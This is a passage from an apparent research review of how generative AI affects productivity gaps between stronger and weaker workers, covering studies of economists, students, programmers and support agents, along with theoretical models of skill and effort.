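It is also hard to tell from a paper's prose whether its author used AI. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, ran a detector of AI-like writing on economics working papers issued since the start of 2023. It flagged only about one in seven of the papers whose authors disclosed using AI. Jiang and Wang's measure may work better, but any such measure will miss economists who use AI for code or data and write the text themselves. Random errors would only make a real pattern harder to see, but errors could create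 a false pattern if senior economists hid the signs of AI use better than juniors, for example by editing more heavily.

Fourie's results, also observational, suggest how well-supported economists might benefit. Papers that disclosed AI use credited 0.55 more named research assistants than other papers by the same economist, and were about a tenth longer. Papers with no disclosure credited 0.83 assistants on average. The extra assistants appeared only on papers whose authors had used AI for operations such as coding and data work, not on those whose authors had used it only for writing. Fourie's explanation is that economists attempt wider studies when AI reduces the work of carrying them out, and wider studies need more people. This is compatible with Jiang and Wang's finding that AI helped economists without assistants, because AI can replace an assistant one economist couldn't afford and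 also enlarge another's project. But the acknowledgements don't show how many hours each assistant worked.

In October 2025, Huang, Long and Pi registered a randomised trial, *The Impact of Generative AI on Research Productivity*. They plan to test more than 400 students in economics and related fields on writing and literature searches, then assign AI at random within each level of proficiency to compare its effect on stronger and weaker researchers.

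### Skill with the AI itself

The studies of entrepreneurs and debaters compared people by their skill at the task itself. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* examines whether skill with the AI matters more. At Texas A&M University, 179 students, most of them engineering undergraduates, had three days to teach themselves how large language models work, studying for at least three hours a day. They were randomly assigned to use either only the free version of ChatGPT or anything except a language model. On the exam that followed, the ChatGPT group scored 56% on average, compared with 48% for the others.

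Anand and Idan found that students' skill with the AI, which they call AI interaction competence, predicted who gained most. Grades and prior knowledge made no significant difference. Novices gained more than students who already knew the subject, but only if they had this skill.

About 150 students finished the study, which is enough to detect the average gain but leaves the finer comparisons uncertain. The result for prior knowledge was not statistically significant, but that doesn't rule out a difference. In an exploratory comparison, the students who knew least did no better with ChatGPT than with ordinary materials. Dropout was also uneven, with twenty people leaving the group without ChatGPT and nine leaving the group with it.

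A bigger worry is how the researchers measured skill with AI. The paper lists it in one place among the things students rated in a survey before the experiment, but says elsewhere that the researchers inferred it from behaviour rather than from students' own ratings. If that behaviour came from the three days of study, the measure may partly reflect who was already learning well, which would make its link with exam scores less surprising.

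Anand and Idan also tested ways to help novices who had ChatGPT. Some received a concept map, an outline of the essential topics and the order in which to study them. They averaged 45%, against 38% for novices without a map. Their scores were also closer together, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points instead of 22. The map helped most with students who were weakest at using the AI. Another group had to study for four hours a day instead of three and did no better.

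The map's effects on the average and on the weakest AI users are significant only at the 10% level. Novices with ChatGPT were split into four groups, so if half of the participants had ChatGPT, those groups averaged at most about 22 people. The exam measured what students had learned, not what they could produce while using AI. Even so, the map is the only intervention in these studies that seems to have narrowed a gap, and it cost almost nothing.

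### What do these settings share?

All of these people faced open-ended problems. A business owner has to decide which of many problems to tackle first, and the students had to decide what was worth learning. The AI also gave them more material than they could use, so they had to choose what to use. Feedback on their choices came late. The debate judges took three to four weeks to return their marks, and an economist may wait years for a journal's decision. Someone with poor judgement can act on bad advice for a long time before finding out.

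Because these features occur together, the studies can't show which one matters most. The Kenyan experiment suggests that choosing which advice to use matters, since the two groups seemed to differ only in the advice they used. The concept map task suggests that open-endedness matters, because students who received a list of topics had less to decide. No study varied how quickly people learned their results.

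Within the same profession, AI can help weaker people most on some tasks and stronger people most on others. Law students near the bottom of the class gained most when AI helped them with exam questions. But David Wakeling, head of AI at the law firm A&O Shearman, says in *Ascension, for some* that top performers have been best at using the technology for strategic decisions. That is one manager's impression, and nobody has measured it.

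Otis and colleagues sorted entrepreneurs by how their businesses were doing, and Roldán-Monés sorted students by marks and scholarships. Only Jiang and Wang compared people by seniority, and theirs is the one study of the three without random assignment. Outside programming, the evidence that experienced people gain most is therefore weaker than the evidence that people who are good at the work gain most.

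The tools in these experiments are also old. A better assistant might have narrowed the gap by steering the weaker Kenyan businesses away from bad choices, or widened it by giving the stronger ones more useful advice. In both Jiang and Wang's model and Benzell and Myers's, a gap can narrow at first and then widen as the technology improves.

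## Why do studies of programmers disagree?

Programming is the one occupation with good evidence both that junior workers gain more from AI and that senior workers do. Programmers took up AI early, and many work on GitHub, a website that stores code and logs every change, so researchers can follow their output closely. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on AI coding assistants, cites five studies in which junior developers seemed to benefit more. The results it reports for senior developers range from a loss to a gain that juniors did not share.

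The studies count different things as output. Programmers save their changes in bundles called commits. When a piece of work is ready, they submit a pull request, a proposal to merge the changes into the shared code, which a colleague usually reviews. Occasionally they publish a finished version of the software, called a release.

### Two large studies with opposite results

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, combines randomised trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a large company that MIT Sloan describes as an electronics manufacturer. The companies gave some of the 4,867 developers in the trials an assistant that suggests code as the programmer types. Developers who used it completed 26% more tasks, measured by pull requests. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%. Less experienced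 developers were more likely to take up the assistant, and their output rose more.

*Who is using AI to code?* (2026), by Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, suggests the opposite. The researchers trained a program to recognise AI-written Python functions (self-contained blocks of code), analysed more than 30 million commits by 160,097 GitHub developers, and estimated how output changed as developers used more AI. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of new functions in the US and that this raised output by 3.6%. According to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, less experienced programmers used AI in 37% of their code and experienced ones in 27%, yet the experienced programmers accounted for the whole gain. Experienced programmers also moved more readily into new kinds of software.

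In a 2025 draft of *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti and colleagues expected heavier AI use by newcomers to narrow the gap, other things being equal. But the final results suggest that veterans gained more from an hour with AI than newcomers did.

The draft's method weakens this comparison because it measured experience by years on GitHub, so a veteran who joined late would look like a beginner. It also relied on a detector to identify AI-written code, and the detector makes mistakes. Random mistakes shrink the estimated effect of AI, and if the detector mislabeled beginners' code as AI-written more often than other programmers' code, the estimate for beginners would shrink most. Daniotti and colleagues also say they did not design the analysis mainly to establish cause and effect.

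### What happened when Italy blocked ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from 1 April 2023 until late that month. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) compared GitHub users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain, more than 36,000 people in all, over four working days before the ban began and four after. They classed people as experienced if they had opened their GitHub account before 2017.

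The ban raised less experienced users' chance of doing productive work on a given day by about two percentage points, from a base of around 23%. Project owners also accepted more of these users' proposed changes. Experienced users' overall output did not change significantly, but they became less likely to close issues (logged bugs and requests), a drop significant only at the 10% level.

The researchers observed people losing access to ChatGPT, so the tool's effect is the reverse of the change they measured. If newcomers produced more without it, it had been reducing their output, and if experienced users closed fewer issues, it had been helping them a little. The ban narrowed the gap between the two groups, so ChatGPT had been widening it, which agrees with Daniotti and colleagues.

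Kreitmeir and Raschky think the newcomers had been losing time to wrong answers, though they could not rule out that ChatGPT had simply been a distraction. They cite a test in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were incorrect, and people overlooked the errors 39% of the time. Current models make far fewer such mistakes.

The ban was also weak. Italians began looking for ways around it within days, and its effect on newcomers peaked two days after the ban began, then shrank. GitHub Copilot, the best-known autocomplete tool, stayed available, so the study does not directly contradict the company trials. Newcomers could have gained from short suggestions inside their code and lost from long, confident answers in a chat window.

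### Experienced programmers working on their own code

The best-known negative result comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. The study recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects were mature and had about 1.1 million lines of code each. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

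The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with an uncertainty range of 2% to 39%. Economists and machine-learning specialists had forecast time savings of nearly 40%.

Screen recordings showed that some of the lost time went to writing prompts, waiting for the AI's replies and checking them, although the programmers wrote less code and searched less for information. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also lost more time on the kinds of task they knew best, and said that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about their projects.

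Every participant in METR's trial was an expert, so the trial cannot show whether beginners would have done better. People who cite it as evidence that AI helps beginners most are comparing its experts with beginners in other studies, who used different tools for different work.

METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. The returning programmers were 18% faster with AI, with a range from 38% faster to 9% slower. The new programmers were 4% faster, with a range from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both ranges include no effect, so either result could be due to chance.

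METR considers these figures unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One programmer never finished a task for which the coin flip had ruled out AI. AI would probably have sped up the missing people and tasks the most, so METR thinks the real speedup was larger.

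Asking programmers directly is not a good substitute. In a survey METR published in May 2026, respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, compared with a 1.3-fold increase a year earlier. METR's staff, who knew how wrong earlier programmers' estimates had been, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

### Three generations of tools

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used the records of more than 100,000 GitHub developers to compare three kinds of AI tool. Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types. Supervised agents edit and run code while the programmer watches, and autonomous agents take on a whole task and return a pull request.

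The researchers matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. They used the earlier year because many developers who seem not to use AI today may use it privately. Autocomplete raised weekly commits by about 40%. Adding supervised agents raised the total gain to about 140%, and adding autonomous agents raised it to 180%.

People often adopt a tool just as they begin a busy spell, which could inflate these figures. To check, the researchers ran the same analysis on two products without AI. Commits showed no lasting rise after people adopted GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, but rose 23% after they adopted Docker, which packages software. Even if busy spells explain all of that 23%, most of the gain from agents remains.

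The less active developers had the larger percentage gains with every kind of tool.

| Developers, by commits before adoption | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | +85% | +217% | +105% |
| Second quarter | +26% | +113% | +35% |
| Third quarter | +21% | +79% | +17% |
| Most active quarter | +21% | +62% | +7% |

In commits, though, the most active developers gained far more. Before autocomplete, the least active quarter averaged 0.9 commits a week and the most active 24.4, so the gains come to roughly 0.8 and 5 extra commits a week. The absolute gap between the groups therefore grew, even though the ratio narrowed. Low activity is also a poor measure of low skill, because the data cover only public projects and an expert who works mostly on a company's private code would look inactive.

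### Why more code leads to few extra releases

Releases rose by only about 30%, with autocomplete accounting for 10 percentage points and supervised agents for 20. Autonomous agents cannot publish a release. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a weak-link model, in which each stage of production needs both the previous stage's output and some human effort. Programmers with AI can write code much faster, but somebody still has to assemble it, review it and decide whether it is fit to publish.

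How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which the mix of two inputs changes when their relative cost changes by 1%. Above 1, plentiful code could largely make up for scarce reviewing. Demirer and colleagues estimate 0.25, which means that code and human effort have to grow almost in step. If a stage's input rises by a factor A, and human effort stays the same, the stage's own output rises by a factor of:

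(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The 0.75 is the weight on the earlier stage's output, and the 0.25 inside the brackets is the weight on human effort. The elasticity is a separate parameter that also equals 0.25, and it gives the exponent, (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228%, a factor of 3.28. Putting 3.28 into the formula gives a factor of 1.55 for files changed, and putting 1.55 back in gives 1.30 for commits. The table compares these results with what the researchers measured.

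| Stage | Autocomplete, from the formula | Autocomplete, measured | Supervised agents, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | starting point | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +55% | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +30% | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +19% | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +13% | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +9% | +10% | +20% |

In this model, even unlimited free code would raise releases by only about 9%, because human effort at the later stages already limits them. Supervised agents raised releases by twice that, which suggests the agents also help with those stages, such as preparing commits and pull requests.

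The model simplifies by holding human effort fixed at every stage, although a programmer who writes code faster can spend the time saved on reviewing. It also uses the same two numbers at every stage. Demirer and colleagues chose those numbers to fit autocomplete's results, so the close match in the table does not independently test the model. The measured decline from lines to releases does not depend on the model, and it appears with both autocomplete and agents.

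Something similar happened in app stores. The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from 30,000–50,000 to about 100,000 by April 2026, but each month's new apps did not get more ratings in total. Either the extra apps were poor, or users had no time to find them.

### Do newer tools favour different people?

Newer tools changed the size of the gain. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the rise in commits levelled off during the summer and autumn of 2025, then grew sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 that November. There was no such growth among early users of autocomplete, whose underlying model did not change during the study. However, *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) found no additional gain from higher-scoring models. It also notes that most earlier studies compare having AI with not having it, so they cannot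 isolate the effect of a better model.

The change of tool explains less about who gains. The less active developers had larger percentage gains with all three generations of tools. Some evidence suggests that experienced developers gain more from agents, but that evidence is about how people use them. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied the agent in Cursor. Nearly two-thirds of users' opening messages asked it to write code, according to the trade publication LeadDev. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* reports that for each extra standard deviation of work experience, developers were 1.6 percentage points more likely to ask for a plan first. People who planned first accepted more of the agent's work.

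The difference in habits is small. Experienced people's higher acceptance rate may mean that they gave clearer instructions or knew which tasks an agent could handle, but it doesn't show that their output rose more.

Agents may also favour some people because those people are likelier to try them. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft between January and April 2026. Those who adopted Claude Code or GitHub's equivalent merged about 24% more pull requests than they would have otherwise, even though they already had older AI tools. Engineers who had been opening at least two pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of trying GitHub's agent than those who had opened none. Colleagues' use was more strongly linked to adoption. The odds were about three times as high when more than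 a quarter of the engineers under the same manager's manager already used the agent as when none did. If more active programmers are also likelier to try agents elsewhere, access could help them more on average even where use helps everyone equally. Microsoft owns GitHub, so it has an interest in the result.

### Task size and familiarity with the code

Gains tend to be smaller on complex tasks, according to *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*. In a laboratory experiment that Becker and colleagues cite, programmers with AI were 56% faster at building a basic web server, a job with countless published examples. METR's volunteers were fixing problems in software with a million lines of code. Juniors usually get smaller and more self-contained jobs, so a tool that is best at small jobs would seem to favour them even if skill made no difference. None of the large studies gave juniors and seniors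 the same tasks, which would test whether skill itself matters.

Familiarity with a project differs from experience, since a programmer with twenty years' experience may be new to the project. METR's first trial supports the idea that AI adds little for people who know the code thoroughly, although Becker and colleagues warn that they had too few tasks to test their explanations separately. The follow-up fits the idea less well, because the new recruits gained less than the returning programmers even though some of them worked on smaller and newer projects, where AI should have helped more. The ranges for the two groups overlap so much that this is only weak evidence against the idea.

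Familiarity with the code could also explain why the results for METR's experts differ from those for Daniotti and colleagues' veterans. An experienced programmer working in unfamiliar code has the judgement to check the AI's work and can still learn from it. The veterans on GitHub branched out into new kinds of software when they used AI, while METR's participants stayed in projects they had worked on for years. No study has yet randomly assigned the same people to familiar and unfamiliar code.

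### What counts as output, and who counts as experienced

The choice of measure can reverse the answer even within one study. Ye (2025), in *Task Efficiency and Signaling in the Age of GenAI*, examined American public companies' open-source projects around the launch of GitHub Copilot. Senior developers became more productive at coding, while juniors created more valuable projects. Ye argues that code became a weaker sign of ability once AI could write it, so juniors with careers to build turned to more creative work. They had reason to worry about their careers, since firms have cut back on junior hiring in coding-heavy roles, according to *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026). Counting commits would have shown a gain only for seniors, and no measure of output shows whether juniors are learning to program.

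But the measure can't be the whole explanation. Demirer and colleagues and Daniotti and colleagues both counted commits on public GitHub, but the first group found a 36% gain from autocomplete alone and the second a 3.6% gain from AI in general. Part of the difference may come from averaging. Demirer and colleagues average each person's percentage change, so someone going from one commit to two counts as much as someone going from 100 to 110. The average gain for these two people is 55%, while their combined output rises by 11%. This method is reasonable for studying the typical developer, but it gives great weight to people who write little code.

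The studies also group programmers differently. Cui and colleagues compared employees by experience, Kreitmeir and Raschky used the age of a GitHub account, and Demirer and colleagues used recent activity. A student with a new account, a newly hired engineer and an expert who rarely posts code in public could each be in the lower group of one study and the upper group of another.

### Trials and observational studies

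The only large randomised comparison by experience, the trials at three companies, found larger gains for newer staff. The results that favour veterans come from studies without random assignment, so the veterans' advantage could be a statistical artefact. But observational studies also disagree with each other, since Demirer and colleagues found larger percentage gains among less active people. The randomised evidence also covers only autocomplete, and programmers have since started using agents as well.

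The best-supported finding is that autocomplete helped newer employees more in ordinary company work. There is no comparable trial of agents yet, and METR's difficulties suggest that such trials are becoming harder to run, because a control group has to work without AI.

Bennett and colleagues at Stanford avoided that problem at an Indian technology services firm. According to the registration of *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (2026), they randomly assigned 6,806 employees to work for a day in August 2026 with no AI, a weaker Claude model, or a choice of models that included stronger ones. The firm removed everyone's usual AI tools beforehand. Participants had 14 programming tasks in an application with unpublished code, so it was new to both them and the AI models. Half of the tasks came as formal specifications and half as transcripts of a non-technical colleague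 describing what was needed.

The researchers separately measured coding knowledge, years of experience, time spent coding, skill with AI, reasoning and working memory, and predicted that AI would help more as each one rose. The registration, last updated on 10 August 2026, contains no results. The design may favour experts, because the researchers dropped any task that the strongest model solved on its first attempt when given the pasted specification. On those tasks, a beginner could have matched an expert by copying the model's answer.

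## Why does AI narrow gaps in some work and widen them in other work?

Studies of programmers conflict on who gains from AI, so the type of job can't fully explain the differences. Researchers have proposed several ways that AI changes what a worker produces. More than one can operate in the same job, and one can narrow the gap between workers while another widens it.

### Spreading the best workers' methods

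AI can narrow gaps by passing on what the best workers do. The support assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied had learned from top agents' chats, and weak agents began to write more like strong ones. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI materials on a university course, argues that in studies where AI narrowed gaps, it either supplied know-how that the weaker users lacked or handled tasks that it did dependably well. One of its examples is a 2024 study by Liao and colleagues, in which inexperienced online sales agents gained nearly six times as much from AI as experienced ones.

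If this were the only mechanism, the weakest workers should gain most each time they use the tool. At Alibaba, they did on some measures but not all. Ni and colleagues estimated that using the assistant in every chat would shorten the whole chat most for the weakest fifth of agents, by 14%. But it would cut the time to identify the customer's problem by 37% for the middle fifth, compared with 16% for the weakest fifth and 17% for the strongest. Regression to the mean should affect this comparison less than comparisons of ratings, because the researchers ranked agents by ratings, not speed. Perhaps agents in the middle fifth know enough to act on a suggestion at once, but not enough to do without it.

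Agents also did more than copy the assistant's suggestions. Using the assistant made them reply 9.5% faster in the opening stage of a chat, where it offers suggestions, and 7.7% faster in the closing stage, where it offers none. A good diagnosis at the start seems to have made the rest of the conversation easier.

An AI tool can only spread methods that somebody has recorded. Companies keep support chats, but few shopkeepers write down why they chose a price.

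### Filling in a missing skill

The weaker writers in Noy and Zhang's experiment caught up using a general chatbot, which had not learned from any employer's best staff but could do the drafting for them. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) separates implementation skills such as drafting from judgement. Judgement includes spotting something worth improving and knowing what to do with a result, as when a doctor chooses a treatment after a diagnosis.

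In Agrawal and colleagues' model, a worker looks for an improvement, tries to make it, and repeats the process until they can't think of any more. A tool replaces implementation skill. In the version used to study inequality, the tool's benefit in each round is its quality divided by the worker's implementation skill, so a worker with half the skill gets twice the benefit. But a worker whose better judgement lets them find twice as many things to improve gets the benefit twice as often. If implementation skill varies enough between workers, inequality first falls as tools improve, then rises because better tools magnify differences in judgement. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that early AI experiments measured only the fall in inequality.

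In that version, workers respond to the tool by putting in less effort, and each attempted improvement is exactly as likely to succeed as before. The only benefit is the effort saved, so a trial that measured only finished work would show no gain for anyone.

Whether AI makes up for someone's weaker skills also depends on which part of the job it takes over. *Harnessing Abundance* (2026) describes a field experiment by Jia and colleagues at a telemarketing company, where AI generated the sales leads and people did the persuading. Skilled agents gained more, because the AI had taken over the routine part of the job and left the part that less skilled agents were worst at. All the agents now regularly faced harder customers. Skilled agents developed new sales scripts from these calls, while less skilled agents wished for standard answers.

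### Judging and checking the answers

Someone also has to decide which of the AI's answers to use. *Verified, not generated* points out that in the studies where gaps widened or people did worse, the user made that decision, not the organisation that supplied the tool. Agrawal and colleagues interpret the Spanish debating competition similarly. ChatGPT improved weaker students' clarity, which they count as implementation, and stronger students' evidence and rebuttals, which they count as judgement. Roldán-Monés did not measure either skill separately, so these labels are a later interpretation.

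An experiment in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024) gives more direct evidence. In it, 732 people looked at 160 photographs and estimated the probability that the person in each was over 21. Some participants, chosen at random, saw an AI's estimate for half of the photographs. The researchers told them that the AI was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best.

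The researchers used the photographs shown without AI to measure each participant's ability, meaning the share of people they classified correctly, and calibration, meaning how closely their confidence matched that share. Someone who is right 75% of the time is perfectly calibrated if they are 75% sure on average. An overconfident person, such as one who is 90% sure but right 60% of the time, will overrule the AI too often.

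People with low ability gained most from the AI. Among people of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 20% more. But less able people also tended to be worse calibrated, which reduced their gains. Caplin and colleagues calculated that if everyone had been well calibrated, the AI would have narrowed the performance gap nearly twice as much. They did not try to improve anyone's calibration, so it is unclear whether training could do so.

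Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, looked for the same pattern among 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. AI raised their average accuracy only slightly, from 90.1% to 90.6%. Among equally well-calibrated radiologists, those whose accuracy was one standard deviation lower gained 0.69 percentage points more. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 0.49 points more. When Martin left calibration out of the analysis, the link between low accuracy and larger gains was half as strong and could have been due to chance.

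Martin measured each radiologist's traits on patients other than the one whose result was being compared, to limit regression to the mean. The findings are still associations, and they weaken in smaller samples. Among the 159 radiologists in the largest of the three groups, neither link was significant at the 5% level.

### Skill at using the tool

People also differ in how well they instruct AI and refine its replies. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* treats this ability as a form of human capital, like schooling, that determines who benefits. This ability is hard to separate from other skills. The more educated Argentines in Cruces and colleagues' experiment wrote more detailed instructions, but may have done so because they understood the problem better.

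The experiment at Boston Consulting Group suggests that writing good prompts and checking answers are different skills. Consultants who took a short course in prompting did slightly better on the shoe exercise than those who had only GPT-4. They did worse on the exercise where GPT-4 was wrong, possibly because better prompts produced more convincing wrong answers.

AI will widen the gap between workers if the best workers are also the best at using AI, and it could narrow the gap if newcomers are better with AI than veterans.

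### Disrupting expert routines

A tool can also make good workers worse by interrupting habits that already worked. Ni and colleagues explain the fall in ratings among Alibaba's top agents this way. These agents spent longer in other chats before returning to a customer, and about half of these absences took them to the opening stage of another chat, where the assistant makes its suggestions. That fits the explanation, but new customers need quick answers with or without AI, so agents might have made these switches anyway. The researchers describe their evidence as consistent with disruption, not proof of it. METR's first trial may be a second case, but all its programmers were experts, so we can't tell from it whether disruption affects experts more than beginners.

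### A model in which the gap narrows and then widens

Benzell and Myers show how one simple rule can produce both results. In their model a job consists of two tasks, and each worker has a fixed skill at each task. In the simplest version, output is:

output = √(skill 1 × skill 2)

The skills multiply, so being good at one task is worth more to someone who is also good at the other. An AI tool can do one of the tasks at a certain level. Workers use the tool for that task if it is better than they are, and otherwise do the task themselves.

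Suppose a strong worker has skills of 9 and 36, and a weak worker has skills of 1 and 4. Without AI, the strong worker produces √(9 × 36) = 18 and the weak worker √(1 × 4) = 2. The table shows what happens when successive versions of an AI tool can do task 1.

| AI's level at task 1 | Strong worker's output | Weak worker's output | Gap | Strong worker's output as a multiple of the weak worker's |
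|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 18 | 2 | 16 | 9 |
| 4 | 18 | 4 | 14 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 18 | 6 | 12 | 3 |
| 16 | 24 | 8 | 16 | 3 |
| 25 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 3 |

Up to level 9, only the weak worker gains from the tool, so the gap narrows. Above level 9 both workers use it, and they differ only in task 2, at which the strong worker is nine times as good. The strong worker's output therefore stays at three times the weak worker's, three being the square root of nine. But the gap in output grows again, because each improvement in the tool combines with a skill of 36 for the strong worker and 4 for the weak one. At level 25 the gap is larger than it was before AI.

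One experiment therefore can't establish how a better tool will affect the gap. A trial at level 9 would show that AI had cut the gap by a quarter, but the next version, at level 16, would restore the original gap. A researcher who compared percentage gains would see no difference between the workers, since both gain 33% from that upgrade.

The gap widens only if doing one task well makes the other more valuable. If output were the plain average of the two skills, the gap would fall from 20 to 16 as the tool improved to level 9, and then stay there however good the tool became. Benzell and Myers's general formula covers both cases and those in between. The model assumes that workers put a fixed amount of effort into each task, so the strong worker can't use the time saved on task 1 to do more of task 2. Benzell and Myers expect that relaxing this assumption would move the turning points but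 not remove them.

If AI can do both tasks better than either worker, the gap disappears, but only because the theoretical model has no other tasks. In a real job, workers would still differ in whatever the AI couldn't do.

### Workers with opposite strengths

The strong worker in that example was better at both tasks. Suppose instead that the strong worker has a skill level of 9 at task 1 and 1 at task 2, while the weak worker has levels of 1 and 4. They produce 3 and 2, a gap of 1. If AI does task 2 at level 4, the strong worker's output doubles to 6 and the weak worker, already at that level, stays at 2, so the gap rises to 4. If AI does it at level 9, they produce 9 and 3, and the gap is 6. This kind of tool helped the weak worker first in the earlier example, but here it helps the strong worker first because it makes up for that worker's low skill at task 2.

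If the AI does task 1 at level 4 instead, the weak worker's output rises to 4 and the strong worker's stays at 3. The gap is still 1, but the weak worker is now ahead. Comparing only the spread of output before and after would suggest that AI had no effect on inequality, so researchers have to follow individual workers to see the reversal.

Whether real workers look more like the first pair or the second depends on the skills. Benzell and Myers cite estimates that cognitive and social skills are positively correlated (0.1 to 0.7), while social and manual skills are negatively correlated (−0.4 to −0.6). They also found a correlation of 0.61 between the mathematics and verbal scores of 1,618 Americans on the SAT, a university entrance test. The correlation was weaker in some industries, such as legal services, but not negative in any. They suggest that this helps explain why most trials have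 found that AI narrows gaps. The tools did cognitive work, at which the same people tend to be good or bad, and were better than the worst workers but not the best. Tools have improved a great deal since those trials, so more jobs may now be in the lower half of the table, where the gap widens.

If a firm hires only people who reach a certain overall standard, an employee who is poor at one task must make up for it at the other. Employees who are better at one task can therefore be worse at the other, even when the two skills go together in the population. Benzell and Myers derive an extreme case in which everyone in a firm has the same output and skills are always opposed. Colleagues would then have no output gap for AI to change, so firms with measurable gaps must fall somewhere between this case and the general population. Still, a trial inside a selective company could find that an AI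 tool widens gaps where an online trial of the same tool, open to anyone, finds that it narrows them.

### What if workers misjudge the tool?

In this model, access to AI never lowers anyone's output, because workers who are better than the tool don't use it. But the consultants with GPT-4 chose the wrong brand more often than those without it, and the weaker Kenyan businesses did worse with the assistant than with a standard guide. People can also trust AI too little or combine its advice badly with their own views. Caplin and colleagues report that an earlier analysis of the radiology experiment found no improvement from AI, although the AI was more accurate than about three-quarters of the radiologists.

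Benzell and Myers acknowledge that the assumption matters, and the first example above shows how much. If the tool does task 1 at level 4 and the strong worker uses it despite having a skill of 9, the strong worker's output falls from 18 to √(4 × 36) = 12. The weak worker produces 4 with the tool, so the gap is 8 instead of 14. An experimenter would record a much narrower gap, mostly because the strong worker's output fell.

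Mistakes by the weak worker widen the gap. If the tool's level is only 0.25, worse than either worker, and the weak worker trusts it, that worker's output falls from 2 to 1 and the gap grows from 16 to 17. The Kenyan result looks more like this case. In the photograph experiment, less able people were worse judges of their own accuracy, so such mistakes may be more common among weaker workers.

### When AI changes how hard people work

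A worker with a good AI tool may also choose to put in less effort. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) models that choice. In the model, skill, effort and AI assistance add up to a total input, and output rises with that total at a decreasing rate. Workers find effort burdensome, so they stop when the extra output isn't worth the extra effort.

Suppose that output equals the sum of a worker's skill, effort and any help from a tool, up to a maximum of 10, and that each unit of effort lowers the worker's payoff by 0.3. A worker with a skill of 2 puts in 8 units of effort, a worker with a skill of 6 puts in 4, and both produce 10. A reliable tool that adds 3 units lets them cut their effort to 5 and 1. Output stays at 10, so the workers gain only by putting in less effort.

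Now suppose the tool adds 6 units but works only four times in five, and workers must choose their effort before they know whether it will work. Extra effort matters only when the tool fails, so an extra unit is worth 0.2 on average, less than the 0.3 workers need to make it worthwhile. They therefore do just enough for the times when the tool works, which is 2 units for the weaker worker and none for the stronger. When it fails, they produce 4 and 6. On average they produce 8.8 and 9.2, so two workers who produced the same amount without AI now produce different amounts, and both produce less than before. Both still consider themselves better off, because they value the saved effort more than the lost output.

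Aouad and colleagues prove that this loss occurs only when the returns to extra input fall at an accelerating rate, as they do near a ceiling. If the decline slows instead, a better tool always raises output. The loss also disappears if workers can tell whether the AI's answer is good before deciding how much work to put in.

Aouad and colleagues assume that skilled people are better at telling when an AI tool has failed, an ability they call AI literacy. In their model, skilled workers do the work themselves when they notice a failure, which keeps their skills sharp. Less skilled workers rely on the tool too much and lose practice. Over time the workforce can split into separate clusters of high and low skill. The split requires a sufficiently capable tool, and it doesn't happen if everyone is equally good at noticing failures.

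Skills can also decline when all workers have the same literacy. Suppose that with weaker AI, 60% of workers are highly skilled and produce 14 units each, while the rest produce 10, for an average of 12.4. Better AI raises the skilled workers' output to 15, but people practise less, and the skilled share falls to 40%. The average drops to 12, even though output at each skill level is no lower. In the model, this can happen only if skills fade quickly without practice and respond more strongly to effort than output does to AI.

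These results are theoretical and assume that workers ignore how today's shortcuts affect their future skills. They also treat AI as a substitute for skill, which Aouad and colleagues think suits writing, coding and customer service better than work in which AI and skill reinforce each other. In Benzell and Myers's model, skills are fixed and the gap changes only when the tool does. In Aouad and colleagues' model, the skills of workers who keep using the same tool can diverge, opening a gap that a trial lasting a few weeks would miss.

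### What would an experiment have to measure?

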